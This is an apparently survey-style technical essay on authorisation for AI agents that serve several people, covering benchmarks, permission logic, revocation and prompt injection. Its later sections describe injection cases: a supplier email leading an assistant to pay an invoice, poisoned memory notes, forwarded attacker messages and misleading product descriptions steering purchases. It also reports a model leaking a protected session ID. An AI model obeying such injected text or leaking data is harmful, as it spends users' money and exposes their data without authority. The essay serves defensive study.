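- **Access control:** the model guards restricted information and has a list of who may see it. Simulated users ask for it over as many as ten rounds, some with false claims of authorisation, urgent appeals or role-play.
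- **Meetings:** the model must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, sometimes by asking for availability that people haven't volunteered.

The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users for whom the model commits no violation, and the usefulness score is the percentage of authorised users who get what they asked for. The selection score combines how many of the accepted instructions were valid with how many of the valid ones the model accepted. All scores are out of 100:

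| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |

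GLM-5.3 had the best average of all 26 models, at 90.5. GPT-5.2 was the only model to score 100 for privacy, but it served only about 61% of authorised users. A model that refused everybody would also score 100, so the privacy score has to be read together with the share of authorised users served.

Nearly every model was less accurate when users gave conflicting instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 94.2% of constraints when instructions agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. Job titles also misled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 6.7 points when the benchmark gave the highest authority to junior staff and stated that titles didn't matter. Three other models were almost unaffected.

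Privacy tended to decline as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, and by then it had failed with about 9 in every 100 unauthorised users. A short test before deployment could easily miss this decline. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a user direct access to a vault but then disclosed the session ID that the vault protected.

Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Yang and colleagues gave four models a register of users, roles and authority levels, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8 points.

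The benchmark's people and organisations are invented, and another model plays the users in two of the scenarios. Replacing that model with a weaker one lowered success at scheduling by 3 to 28 points. Human reviewers checked only a sample of 60 cases. A hierarchy of authority also fits Alice and Bob poorly, because neither outranks the other and each has permissions that the other lacks. The access-control scenario is closer to their situation, but it puts the secret in the model's context from the start, so it measures how well a model keeps a secret it has already read. The company can often avoid giving the model the secret at all.

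### Taking the decision away from the model

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved permission decisions into software around the model and tested the result on two of the three Muses-Bench scenarios. Their system handles a request in four stages:

1. A gatekeeper, which is ordinary code, looks up what each user may see before any model runs.
2. A mediator, which uses a model, writes a short plan for each user, such as "grant" or "refuse but help". It receives the permissions as fixed facts that it must not change.
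3. A separate worker, also a model, answers each user without seeing the other users' conversations.
4. A compliance checker, again ordinary code, searches every reply for restricted strings. If it finds one that the user may not see, it replaces the reply with a standard refusal.

They compared this with the single-agent set-up from Muses-Bench in 216 access-control scenarios:

| Model | Privacy, single agent | Privacy, Harness-MU | Usefulness, single agent | Usefulness, Harness-MU |
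|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The gains in usefulness are the more informative result. Three of the four models served nearly every authorised user. A worker with one user and a clear instruction to grant access has less reason to refuse.

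The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the checker removes replies that contain a restricted string and the score counts those same replies. A working checker therefore guarantees a score of 100. A worker could describe a salary of 52,000 as "a little over fifty thousand" and neither the checker nor the score would catch it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks could get past a search for exact words.

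Before the final check, DeepSeek's workers scored 93.2 for privacy, barely above the single agent's 92.6, so the other stages had achieved little. A worker can't normally repeat a secret it has never seen, so restricted information was apparently still reaching workers whose users had no right to it, even though the conversations were separate.

GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy on conflicting instructions rose from 30.9% to 78.1%. The system told workers which constraints they had failed and let them try again. This correction loop used the same automatic checks that produced the final score, but it accounted for only 6.5 percentage points of the gain.

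In the access-control scenarios with DeepSeek, Harness-MU used about five times as many tokens (units of text) as the single agent (151,600 against 29,800 per scenario). It still finished 11% sooner because the workers ran in parallel. Fan and colleagues did not test actions such as database updates or emails. A search for restricted strings would be of little use against a wrongful payment, because the harm is in the transaction, not the wording of a reply.

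### A separate process for each principal

A simpler design runs a separate process for each user, as before, but also gives each process its own memory and token store. When Bob logs in, the application starts a process with Bob's tokens, files and conversation history. Alice's payroll token is in another process. If Bob asks for the cost of the search project, the model may still try to look up salaries, but it has no token to get them. The second of Gallo's four conditions fails, because Bob's deputy no longer holds the privilege.

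Data has to be separated as well as conversations. Yang and colleagues reran their access-control cases with the attacker alone in the conversation and the secret still in the model's context. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.1, and two other models also did worse. The presence of legitimate users had apparently made these three models more likely to follow the policy. A shared cache, search index or log can similarly undo the separation by bringing payroll figures into Bob's process without a token.

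Some mixing of authority remains. Each process may need the company's permission to record usage, much as the compiler needed permission to write STAT. It is safer for the application that starts the processes to keep the company's token and write the log itself. That application also has access to everyone's tokens, but it chooses among them by login, and engineers can test a fixed rule far more thoroughly than a model's judgement.

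For a single company, this is a better first step than proof of continuity because it works with existing certificates and tokens, and nobody has to work out which message caused an action. It doesn't protect an agent that several principals' processes share. For example, if Alice's process and Bob's both send work to one payment agent that holds tokens for many people, that agent can also become a confused deputy. The company must then divide that agent by principal too, or make each request carry evidence of its origin, which proof of continuity is designed to provide.

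The main drawback of separation is that some tasks legitimately need data from both people. Calculating the project's cost requires the repository, which shows who worked on it, and payroll, which shows what they earn, but neither process can read both. Giving Bob's process the payroll token would bring back the original problem. Proof of continuity does not remove this limitation, because it never merges two chains.

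If Alice agrees, her process could instead receive the list of engineers from Bob's process, calculate their total salary cost and send back only that figure. Even the total can disclose too much, because if one engineer did all the work and the quarter's salary cost was 15,000, Bob can infer that the engineer earns 5,000 a month. The company therefore needs a rule for joint permission that covers both what each person's process may read and what it may release.

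## Combining and withdrawing the permissions of several principals

A rule for joint permission has to distinguish requests made for Alice, requests made for Bob and requests that both of them make. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) introduced a logic that can express these differences. The logic was intended for workstations that contacted servers for their users, but it also suits a shared assistant.

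### A logic for who is asking

A principal in this logic can be a person, a machine, a group or a cryptographic key. These are the main expressions, applied to the assistant:

- **Alice says *pay*:** Alice asks for the payment.
- **Alice controls *pay*:** the payment service trusts Alice on this matter, so if she asks for the payment, it pays.
- **Alice ⇒ Finance:** Alice speaks for the finance group, so if she asks for something, the group counts as having asked.
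- **(Alice ∧ Bob) says *publish*:** Alice and Bob both ask for publication.
- **(Assistant | Alice) says *pay*:** the assistant quotes Alice, telling the service that she asked for the payment.
- **(Assistant for Alice) says *pay*:** the assistant quotes Alice, and she has also made it her delegate.

An access list is a set of "controls" statements. If the payment service's list has an entry for the Finance group, Alice can use that entry because her request for a payment counts as the group's request, which the service trusts. A key can speak for its owner in the same way. An identity certificate establishes that Alice's key speaks for Alice, so the service treats a request signed with that key as hers.

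A quotation alone proves only that the assistant made the claim. A delegation certificate from Alice adds evidence that she appointed the assistant. Abadi and colleagues define the combination with an imaginary principal, *D*, that repeats quotations only from appointed delegates:

Assistant for Alice = (Assistant ∧ *D*) | Alice.

Alice's certificate tells the service that whenever the assistant quotes her, *D* does too. Nobody has to run *D*, which exists only to make the proofs work. A useful equation follows from the definition:

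Assistant for (Alice ∧ Bob) = (Assistant for Alice) ∧ (Assistant for Bob).

Acting for two people jointly therefore means making the same request once for each of them. Preparing the report on the search project's cost isn't acting jointly, because reading payroll for Alice and reading the repository for Bob are different requests.

In the logic, the merged permission list amounts to "Assistant controls *read payroll*", which is flawed because it applies no matter who the assistant is working for. With an entry for "Assistant for Alice" instead, the payroll service could refuse the same request when the assistant makes it for Bob.

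The service still relies on the assistant to quote the right person, because Alice's certificate proves only that she appointed it. Alice can limit the damage from a wrong quotation by delegating in a role, such as "Alice as payroll reader". The role has fewer permissions than she does, and the assistant can't drop it on its own. The logic also omits timestamps and expiry dates, so it can't distinguish a new request from a replayed one.

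No algorithm can decide every question that can be expressed in the full logic, and even a fairly general version of the access problem takes exponential time. Abadi and colleagues therefore restrict access lists to simpler entries, which a service checks by looking for a part of the request that matches each part of the entry. If the entry for publishing is "(Assistant for Alice) ∧ (Assistant for Bob)", a request for Alice alone fails because nothing in it matches Bob's part. If the entry is "Alice ∧ Bob", the service would refuse the assistant even if both had appointed it, because the entry mentions no delegate. A company therefore has to decide explicitly whether agents may exercise joint authority.

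### Four rules for combining permissions

Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or expands the grant. A company can combine grants in advance or count approvals for each action, which gives it at least four possible rules:

- **Union:** the assistant may do anything that either person may do.
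- **Intersection:** the assistant may do only what both people may do.
- **Either's consent:** the assistant may act if one person who has the permission approves the action.
- **Both's consent:** the assistant may act only if both people approve the action.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a document together. The document service lists each of them as an owner with the right to publish, but the company doesn't want either to publish without the other. In the requests below, only the person asking has approved the action:

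| Request | Right answer | Union | Intersection | Either's consent | Both's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks to read payroll | Allow | Allow | Refuse (wrong) | Allow | Refuse (wrong) |
| Bob asks to pay an invoice of 4,800 | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Alice asks to publish the document | Refuse | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) | Refuse |

Using the union of Alice's and Bob's permissions gives the right result for the payroll request only because Alice is asking. It would also let Bob read payroll. Using the intersection leaves the assistant able to do almost nothing, because Alice and Bob share a permission only on the document. Requiring both to consent protects the document, but it also reveals Alice's payroll work to Bob and lets him veto it.

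Either's consent handles the everyday requests correctly because it checks that the person approving has the permission. It fails on the document because Alice has the right to publish it but shouldn't use that right without Bob, and one person's list of permissions can't express that condition. Removing the right to publish from both lists wouldn't help, because the assistant then couldn't publish under this rule even if both owners agreed.

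The right rule depends on the resource, so each action needs its own entry:

- **Read payroll:** Assistant for Alice
- **Pay an invoice of up to 5,000:** Assistant for Alice
- **Publish the document:** (Assistant for Alice) ∧ (Assistant for Bob)

For payments above 5,000, the company might require approval from any two people in finance. In the basic logic, this rule takes one entry for each pair, or 15 entries for a department of six. Abadi and colleagues suggest adding variables so that a single entry could cover any two different members of a group.

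Intersection works better for combining a person's permissions with an agent's. The software company Red Hat built a demonstration in which an agent can open only the documents that both it and its user are allowed to see. One user, with access to finance and administration, can open three of the demonstration's five main documents directly but only two through an agent limited to finance and engineering. This restriction is intentional, because the agent has a narrower job than the user. The demonstration doesn't cover two users who share an agent.

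### When several people read the answer

One principal's approval may let an agent read payroll data, but it doesn't determine who else may see the result. In a shared chat channel, every member can see the agent's answer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, describes a hypothetical chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a channel. Because the agent can read salaries under the officer's permissions, it may disclose them to members who have no right to see them. According to the paper, there is no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that all members share.

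Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes working out the shared permissions before the agent retrieves anything, then giving it a token limited to those permissions, so the salaries never reach the model. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity software company Okta, applies the argument a little too widely. The article attributes four vulnerabilities from 2025 to systems that checked who could retrieve data but not who would receive it. In one of them, at ServiceNow, an attacker needed only an email address to impersonate a user. A check on recipients would probably have identified the attacker as that user and let the data through.

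Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, gives a precise version of the rule for a personal agent that remembers things from many conversations. Let *V* be the set of people reading the current conversation and Aud(*m*) the set of people allowed to see item *m*. The item may enter the model's context only if

*V* ⊆ Aud(*m*).

Liu sets an item's audience to the people present when the agent recorded it. A company could instead take the audience from the permissions on the source. A payroll figure would then have the audience {Alice}, and a repository file would have the audience {Bob}. In a channel with both people, *V* = {Alice, Bob}, so the assistant could use neither item. It could still use the payroll figure in a private conversation with Alice and the file in one with Bob.

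Adding a reader can never make more information available. If the system can't establish who is reading, it assumes that everyone is and uses only public items. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a business platform that instead fell back to a login with wider access when its gateway failed to tie a session to a particular workspace. As a result, users' requests reached material outside their intended limits, even though nobody had attacked the platform.

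### The cost of the shared-audience rule

The rule becomes restrictive in large channels. If each member may see 90% of the company's files, and the gaps are independent, ten members can all see only about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰). Real permissions usually overlap more, because people in one team tend to have similar access, but a single guest from outside the company could reduce the usable material to almost nothing.

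The rule also blocks some harmless answers. If the assistant tells Alice a release date in one private conversation and Bob the same date in another, it records two items with two audiences and can use neither in their shared channel, even though both people already know the date. Liu accepts this because the assistant would otherwise have to infer from the content who knows what, and a wrong inference would leak information.

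Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, used 10,000 artificial histories of conversations among several people to test whether the rule also makes permitted information harder to find. Searching without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled. Two implementations of the rule put none into 200,000 contexts, as expected, because the rule excludes such items by design.

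The rule also improved the search, at least in artificial conversations with correctly identified readers. In the hardest version of the test, the five items retrieved for each question under the rule included 97% of the relevant permitted evidence on average, compared with 67% for the unchecked search and 74% for a separate memory for each conversation. The unchecked search missed permitted evidence because forbidden items took up some of the five places. However, the rule prevents the assistant from answering some questions fully.

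Liu gives a derived item, such as a summary or calculation, the intersection of its sources' audiences. The search project's total salary cost comes from payroll, with the audience {Alice}, and the repository, with the audience {Bob}, so its audience is empty. Neither Alice nor Bob can see it without an explicit exception. In Liu's system, each exception covers one item and one exact audience, and doesn't carry over to anything derived from that item. If one exception lets Alice and Bob see the total and another lets Alice and a colleague see it, the assistant still can't post it where all three are reading.

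Combining sources can reveal something readers shouldn't know, even when every reader is allowed to see every source. Tallam calls this "aggregation inference" and regards it as unsolved in general. A company can forbid particular combinations and record the sources behind each answer, but it has to identify the dangerous combinations in advance.

Replying to each user separately avoids some of the drawbacks of a shared reply. Under Fan and colleagues' per-user plans, Alice could receive the payroll figure privately while Bob receives a refusal. Their instructions for writing the plans forbid notes such as "only Alice can access this", because the list of people with access can itself be confidential.

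Deciding what to say in the channel is harder. Tallam argues that a system shouldn't present an answer as complete when it left out an important source. But announcing that a file is missing reveals that the file exists. Liu's direct lookup avoids this by giving the same "not found" reply for absent and forbidden items. The assistant could attach a notice to every answer in the channel saying that the answer uses only information open to all current members. This would warn readers without revealing whether anything was missing. The notice wouldn't stop people who join later from scrolling back to read old answers.

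### What a token can express

A standard exchanged token names one person at the top and has no place for a second person whose approval counts equally. The OAuth draft on delegation chains by Liu and colleagues keeps the original user as the subject at every step. It also requires the recipient of authority in each record to be the one who passes it on in the next, so it can't record delegation paths that meet at one agent. It leaves such paths to future extensions.

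Even one person's delegation can easily become ambiguous, as Red Hat's demonstration shows. Its tokens put the agent in the subject field and the user in the `act` field, the reverse of the standard's arrangement. A service that followed the standard would treat the user as acting for the agent, while one that followed Red Hat's arrangement would treat the agent as acting for the user, even though both could verify the signature.

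Based on the equation for joint requests, the assistant could publish the document with existing tokens by presenting one for Alice and one for Bob to a document service that requires both. An ordinary OAuth request carries a single access token, so the service would need its own method of collecting the second. It would also have to check that both approvals cover the same text. If Alice approves Monday's version and Bob approves Tuesday's, both tokens are valid but the owners haven't agreed on either version. Including a hash of the document in each approval would let the service detect the mismatch.

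### Two valid and opposite orders

If Bob asks the assistant to pay an invoice, the request lacks a permission that Alice can supply by approving the payment. But another valid credential doesn't resolve a conflict between two people who both have the permission. Suppose the company drops its joint-consent policy and lets either owner decide whether to publish the document. Alice tells the assistant to publish it today, and Bob tells the assistant to keep it private. Both orders come with genuine tokens, but the tokens don't show which one the assistant should follow.

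The 1993 logic doesn't help when principals give contradictory orders. If the service trusts Alice on "publish" and Bob on "do not publish", it must accept both statements. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that Bob may read payroll. The practical checking method avoids this only because it ignores the meaning of requests. It would approve each order separately, and the outcome would depend on which one the assistant carried out last.

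Research on conflicting instructions generally specifies in advance which instruction takes priority. Yang and colleagues supply an authority ranking with their benchmark. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns privilege values at random and uses them to determine the correct instruction. Such tests show whether a model can apply a given ranking, but not how it should act when there is none, as with Alice and Bob.

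The company has to choose one. Requiring both owners to consent favours the status quo, though it looks neutral. Bob can keep the document private by refusing to consent to publication. If removal also needs both owners' consent, he can keep a published document public even after Alice finds a serious error in it. A sensible policy would let either owner stop publication or take the document down temporarily, then ask a named manager to decide. For a dispute over the title, following the latest instruction may be good enough, since anyone can change the title back.

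### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Overlapping permissions also complicate withdrawal. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, examine which agents should lose their authority when somebody cancels one delegation. Suppose the company runs a process for Alice, *A*, and a process for Bob, *B*, and that both may read a folder of project plans. Each process independently authorises a search agent, *C*, to read the folder. The search agent in turn authorises a translation agent, *D*:

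```
          +--> A --+
company --+        +--> C --> D
          +--> B --+
```

The company is the root, from which all the authority comes. Under VERA's rule, an agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the root. Let *G* be the whole graph and reach(*G*) the set of agents with such a path. If somebody withdraws delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

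*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*).

These are the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal and aren't reachable afterwards. For the search and translation agents, the rule gives these results:

| Withdrawn | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| *A* → *C* | None |
| *B* → *C* | None |
| *C* → *D* | *D* |
| *A* → *C* and *B* → *C* | *C* and *D* |

When Alice withdraws her delegation, *C* can still read the folder because Bob's delegation still allows it. A system that cancels everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop both *C* and *D*. This over-revocation needlessly interrupts Bob's work. Cancelling everything downstream is correct only when each agent has a single source of authority, as in a tree.

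The OAuth draft on delegation chains cancels tokens rather than agents, which avoids some of this. If *C* holds one token derived from Alice's and another derived from Bob's, cancelling Alice's leaves the second valid. But if *C* used Alice's token to create *D*'s, *D* has to stop until *C* issues it a new one, even though *C* still has the authority to do so.

The opposite error, under-revocation, can occur when delegations cross company boundaries. Suppose only Alice's process authorises *C*, and *D* belongs to the supplier. Withdrawing *A* → *C* should now stop both agents. If the company cancels only the delegations in its own records, it stops *C*, but *D* keeps access that nobody authorises any more.

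### Why separate withdrawals don't add up

The company can get the wrong answer if it calculates the effects of several simultaneous withdrawals separately and adds the results. In the table, withdrawing either *A* → *C* or *B* → *C* alone stops nobody, but withdrawing both should stop *C* and *D*, because they lose both of their paths.

The error comes from calculating each result on the original graph. The company gets the right answer if it removes Alice's delegation first and then evaluates Bob's withdrawal on the updated graph, but not if two servers process the withdrawals at the same time, each using the old graph. VERA therefore accepts a set of withdrawals and compares the graph before and after all of them. In tests on random graphs with many shared agents, adding up separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals. A company is likely to withdraw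 many delegations together in an emergency.

### How another organisation can check the result

The supplier shouldn't have to trust the company's list of cancelled agents, or ask a central server about it. VERA lets the supplier check the list from signed evidence:

1. For every agent that keeps its authority, the company supplies an unbroken path of signed delegations from the root.
2. For every agent that loses its authority, the company supplies the full list of delegations which that agent had accepted, signed by the agent's own organisation.
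3. The supplier checks that each delegation on such a list is either withdrawn or comes from another agent that has lost its authority.
4. The supplier compares both groups with a signed roster, on which every agent must appear in exactly one group.

Without the lists of accepted delegations, somebody could leave out *B* → *C* and make the search agent appear cut off. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds and checking the evidence took about 460. A service does this work when it receives a withdrawal, so tool calls don't have to wait for it.

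### What the replays found

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They built signed delegation graphs from the records of these 500 runs, then replayed 1,960 withdrawals under different rules. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one source of authority.

Cancelling everything downstream gave the right result for 35.7% of withdrawals. Cancelling only the downstream agents within one organisation was right for 49%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another organisation. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent still had another source of authority. The VERA system kept that agent running every time, while cancelling everything downstream always stopped it. VERA rejected all 760 attempts to cheat with unauthorised signatures or missing delegations.

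VERA was right for all 1,960 withdrawals, but the researchers judged correctness by VERA's own definition, so this shows only that the software implements that definition. The workflows were the researchers' own, and the 20 repetitions were deterministic, so the percentages don't indicate how often these errors occur in business use. The researchers also examined the code of 28 open-source LangGraph applications and extracted 47 workflow graphs, 31 of which had a step that could be reached from more than one other step. The graphs show the order of operations, not who authorised whom, but they suggest that converging paths are common.

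### Where the rule stops working

Under VERA, either source of authority is enough, which is wrong for the jointly owned document. Suppose Alice and Bob both authorise *C* to publish it, and Alice then changes her mind. The path through *B* remains, so VERA would let *C* publish without her consent. Under a joint-consent rule, *C* should lose its authority as soon as either owner withdraws. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that permissions that need every source, or some minimum number of them, require a different calculation.

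The company also needs a separate graph for each permission, because a combined graph would recreate the problem with the merged permission list. If Alice authorises *C* to read payroll and Bob authorises it to read the repository, a combined graph shows two paths to *C*. When Alice withdraws her permission, Bob's path remains, so *C* would still appear to have access to payroll.

VERA doesn't deliver withdrawals either. It determines what a service should do once it has received one, but a notice can arrive late or an attacker can block it. If an agent makes *v* calls per second, a service relies on stored permissions for *L* seconds, and a notice takes *δ* seconds to arrive, the agent can make about

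*v*(*L* + *δ*)

calls after the withdrawal. At two calls per second, with a storage time of 60 seconds and a delay of 30, that is 180 calls. Tallam favours limiting the number of operations between checks, citing a 2026 analysis by Parakhin. With a limit of ten, a faster agent would simply have to check more often.

A company must also decide when to check permissions during a long task. If the assistant checks only at the start and Alice withdraws her permission halfway through a report, it will continue to read her data. Tallam prefers a check at each access, although this can leave the task half finished. Another check before delivery can stop the assistant from sending out a report that it no longer has permission to share, though some work is then wasted. For a payment or a publication, the last useful time to check is just before the action, because a later withdrawal can't undo it.

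## Instructions that reach an agent through its context

A check just before a payment can confirm that Alice still has the right to make it, but not that she asked for it. Suppose again that she wants only a summary of the day's mail, but the assistant obeys a line in the supplier's message and pays an invoice of 4,800. The argument behind this example has four steps:

1. A valid credential shows which agent sent a request and what that agent may do.
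2. The model derives the request from everything in its context, including text from people who have no authority over the agent.
3. The credential doesn't cover that derivation.
4. A valid request may therefore carry out a stranger's instruction.

Every credential in the example is valid, from the assistant's certificate to the delegation chain. Running a separate process for Alice makes no difference, because the email arrived in her own mailbox. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, describes the same gap. It says provenance can establish where an agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

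The argument assumes only that models sometimes obey such text. In reply, the company could sign instructions as well as credentials, so that its checks cover what the model reads, or it could wait for models that reliably ignore instructions from strangers.

### Injection as a failure of authorisation

Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way around authorisation, whereas many defences treat it as a weakness in how models understand language, to be reduced by training or filtering. The assistant has permission to read the supplier's email but not to take orders from it. If it obeys anyway, it becomes a confused deputy that uses Alice's authority on the supplier's behalf. The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do at that moment, not on how cleverly the email is worded.

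The company can act on this view by restricting the assistant's permissions, which it controls, even though it can't retrain a model that it rents from a provider. For example, Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent that has read outside content should lose its right to make changes for the rest of the session unless it gets fresh authorisation. The assistant could still summarise the supplier's email, but it would need new approval to make a payment.

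Benchmarks mostly count how often a model obeys an injected instruction. Surapani and colleagues would also measure what the agent is able to do when it obeys. An agent that obeys one time in ten but can only draft replies may be safer than one that obeys one time in a hundred but can empty an account.

Memory makes the problem harder to trace. If the assistant saves a note from the supplier's email, the note can influence a payment weeks later, in a session where nobody opens the email. By then the note looks like part of the assistant's own records. Surapani and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents were more vulnerable to false memories than to direct injections.

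They go too far, though, in calling injection defence and authorisation "the same problem seen from two directions". The supplier's text could lead the assistant to tell Alice that a dispute over a bill has been settled, and she might then pay the bill herself. A permission check would not prevent this, because the assistant has made no unauthorised call. Only a model less likely to accept the email's claims would help.

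### A formal account

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a secure action by four properties:

- **Task alignment:** the work as a whole serves a permitted objective that the user set.
- **Action alignment:** this particular action serves that objective.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources.
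- **Data isolation:** information flows only where permissions allow.

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a violation of both action alignment and source authorisation. Paying the invoice during a summary violates both. They require both violations because outside text often contains legitimate guidance. For example, someone who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to follow the instruction about oven temperature.

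To apply the definition to an action *a*, a checker needs three functions:

- *I*(*a*) gives the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
- *L*(*x*) gives the sources of an input *x*.
- *H*(*a*) is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't.

If *A* is the set of authenticated sources, an injection has occurred when *H*(*a*) = 0 and some input in *I*(*a*) has a source outside *A*. Alice's token supplies none of these functions. Siu and colleagues call them oracles because they specify what a perfect checker would know without explaining how to build one. Finding *I*(*a*) is an open problem because it requires tracing which words in a model's context caused its output.

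The definition can miss an injection when the stranger's instruction fits the task. Suppose Alice does ask the assistant to pay the invoice, and a fraudulent email supplies the account number. The payment serves her task, so *H*(*a*) = 1 and the email doesn't count as an injection. Yet in a similar example from Siu and colleagues, a recipe website chooses the payment card for a grocery order, and they classify this as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. That classification can't follow from their formula for a secure action. The formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever *H*(*a*) = 1, but it also requires *H*(*a*) = 1 for every action, so the condition on sources never changes the result.

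The example is sounder than the formula. A corrected formula would check where each sensitive detail, such as the account number, came from, as well as whether the payment fits the task.

The framework also assumes one agent working for one user, as Siu and colleagues acknowledge. If Alice and Bob are both logged in, *A* contains both of them. A comment by Bob that redirected Alice's payment would then count as coming from an authenticated source, although Bob has no authority over payments.

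Even so, the framework helps to explain which defences work. Siu and colleagues compare results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts injected instructions into realistic tasks. A detector that screens inputs cut successful attacks by 86%, and a filter that limits the agent to relevant tools cut them by 88%. Methods that only mark outside text or repeat the user's request cut them by at most 28%. However, the detector also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

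### Signing the instructions

If the trouble comes from a stranger's text, the company could sign its legitimate instructions and refuse to act on anything else. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, develop this idea in detail:

1. Alice's request becomes a signed root prompt, with a policy that lists allowed and denied resources.
2. For each further step, the agent creates a new prompt that carries the original request and the signature of the previous prompt. The agent signs the new prompt.
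3. The new prompt's policy is the intersection of the previous policy, the tool's policy and the company's policy, so no step can gain permissions.
4. An enforcement point checks the signature and the policy before the tool runs.

The system also links the agent's history in a chain of hashes. If *h*ₙ is the current hash, σ the signature on the next tool request and *r* its result, then

*h*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(*h*ₙ, σ, *r*),

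where *H* is again a hash function. An attacker can't insert a false record that Alice is an administrator, because the later hashes would no longer match. Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms, though they describe only representative attacks and leave the full evaluation to unpublished appendices.

The supplier's email can lead to a payment without violating any of these controls. The assistant fetches it with an authorised mail search, so it enters the chain as the genuine result of that search. If the model then derives the step "pay 4,800", the assistant signs that step with its own valid key, and Alice's policy allows it. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example of a malicious document, the system blocks the attack because the policy forbids access to credential files. The system doesn't need to establish who wrote the instruction,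 and it would allow one that complied with the policy.

Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their method doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. An optional final layer uses a model to score how far a step has drifted from the original request. That layer might catch a search for passwords while the agent is preparing a sales report, but it might miss an invoice payment, which is a plausible part of dealing with Alice's mail.

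Software outside the conversation has to verify a message's signature or tag, using a key that the attacker lacks. *A2AS* (2025), a related proposal, puts a short integrity hash in the markers around each user prompt. If the model itself had to judge these markers, an attacker could try to imitate them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains more generally that no reader can identify a message's origin from text that an attacker can write.

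### Authorship and authority to command

The 1993 access-control logic distinguishes making a request from having the authority to get it carried out. A valid signature on the supplier's email establishes "Supplier says *pay*". The payment service would also need "Supplier controls *pay*" to act on that request alone, and nobody has granted the supplier that authority.

| What the assistant reads | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
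|---|---|---|
| A message that Alice forwards | Alice sent it | Whether she wants the assistant to act on the quoted text |
| A document from the supplier | The supplier issued it | Whether it is true, and whether to pay |
| A tool's description | The publisher wrote it and nobody has altered it | Whether following it serves Alice |
| A message from another agent | That agent sent it | Whose text led the agent to send it |

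**Forwarded text.** Alice might forward an attacker's email to ask whether it is genuine. Her signature would cover the whole message, including the attacker's words. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested a related case with 100 invented email threads. In each, a colleague forwarded an outsider's message and asked for both an internal task that the agent was allowed to do and a reply to the outsider that nobody had authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the reply in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit rule that messages to outsiders needed approval reduced this to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. The colleague was genuine in every case, so verifying their signature would not have prevented the unauthorised replies.

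Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records each purchase in three signed documents: the user's intent, the cart and the payment. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested AP2's sample software with misleading product descriptions. Instructions in some of these descriptions led the agent to look up another user's payment details in 90% of trials and to build an altered cart in 56%. Both attacks left discrepancies that could be caught by comparing records.

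A third kind of description made a factual claim instead of giving an instruction, such as that the cheaper of two matching products was no longer available and the more expensive one had replaced it. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent chose the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials. The cart matched the listing and the signatures were valid. A rule that merchants can't give the agent instructions wouldn't have helped either, because the merchant gave none. Louck and colleagues can only bring the choice to the user's attention, by asking for confirmation when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user hasn't set a budget.

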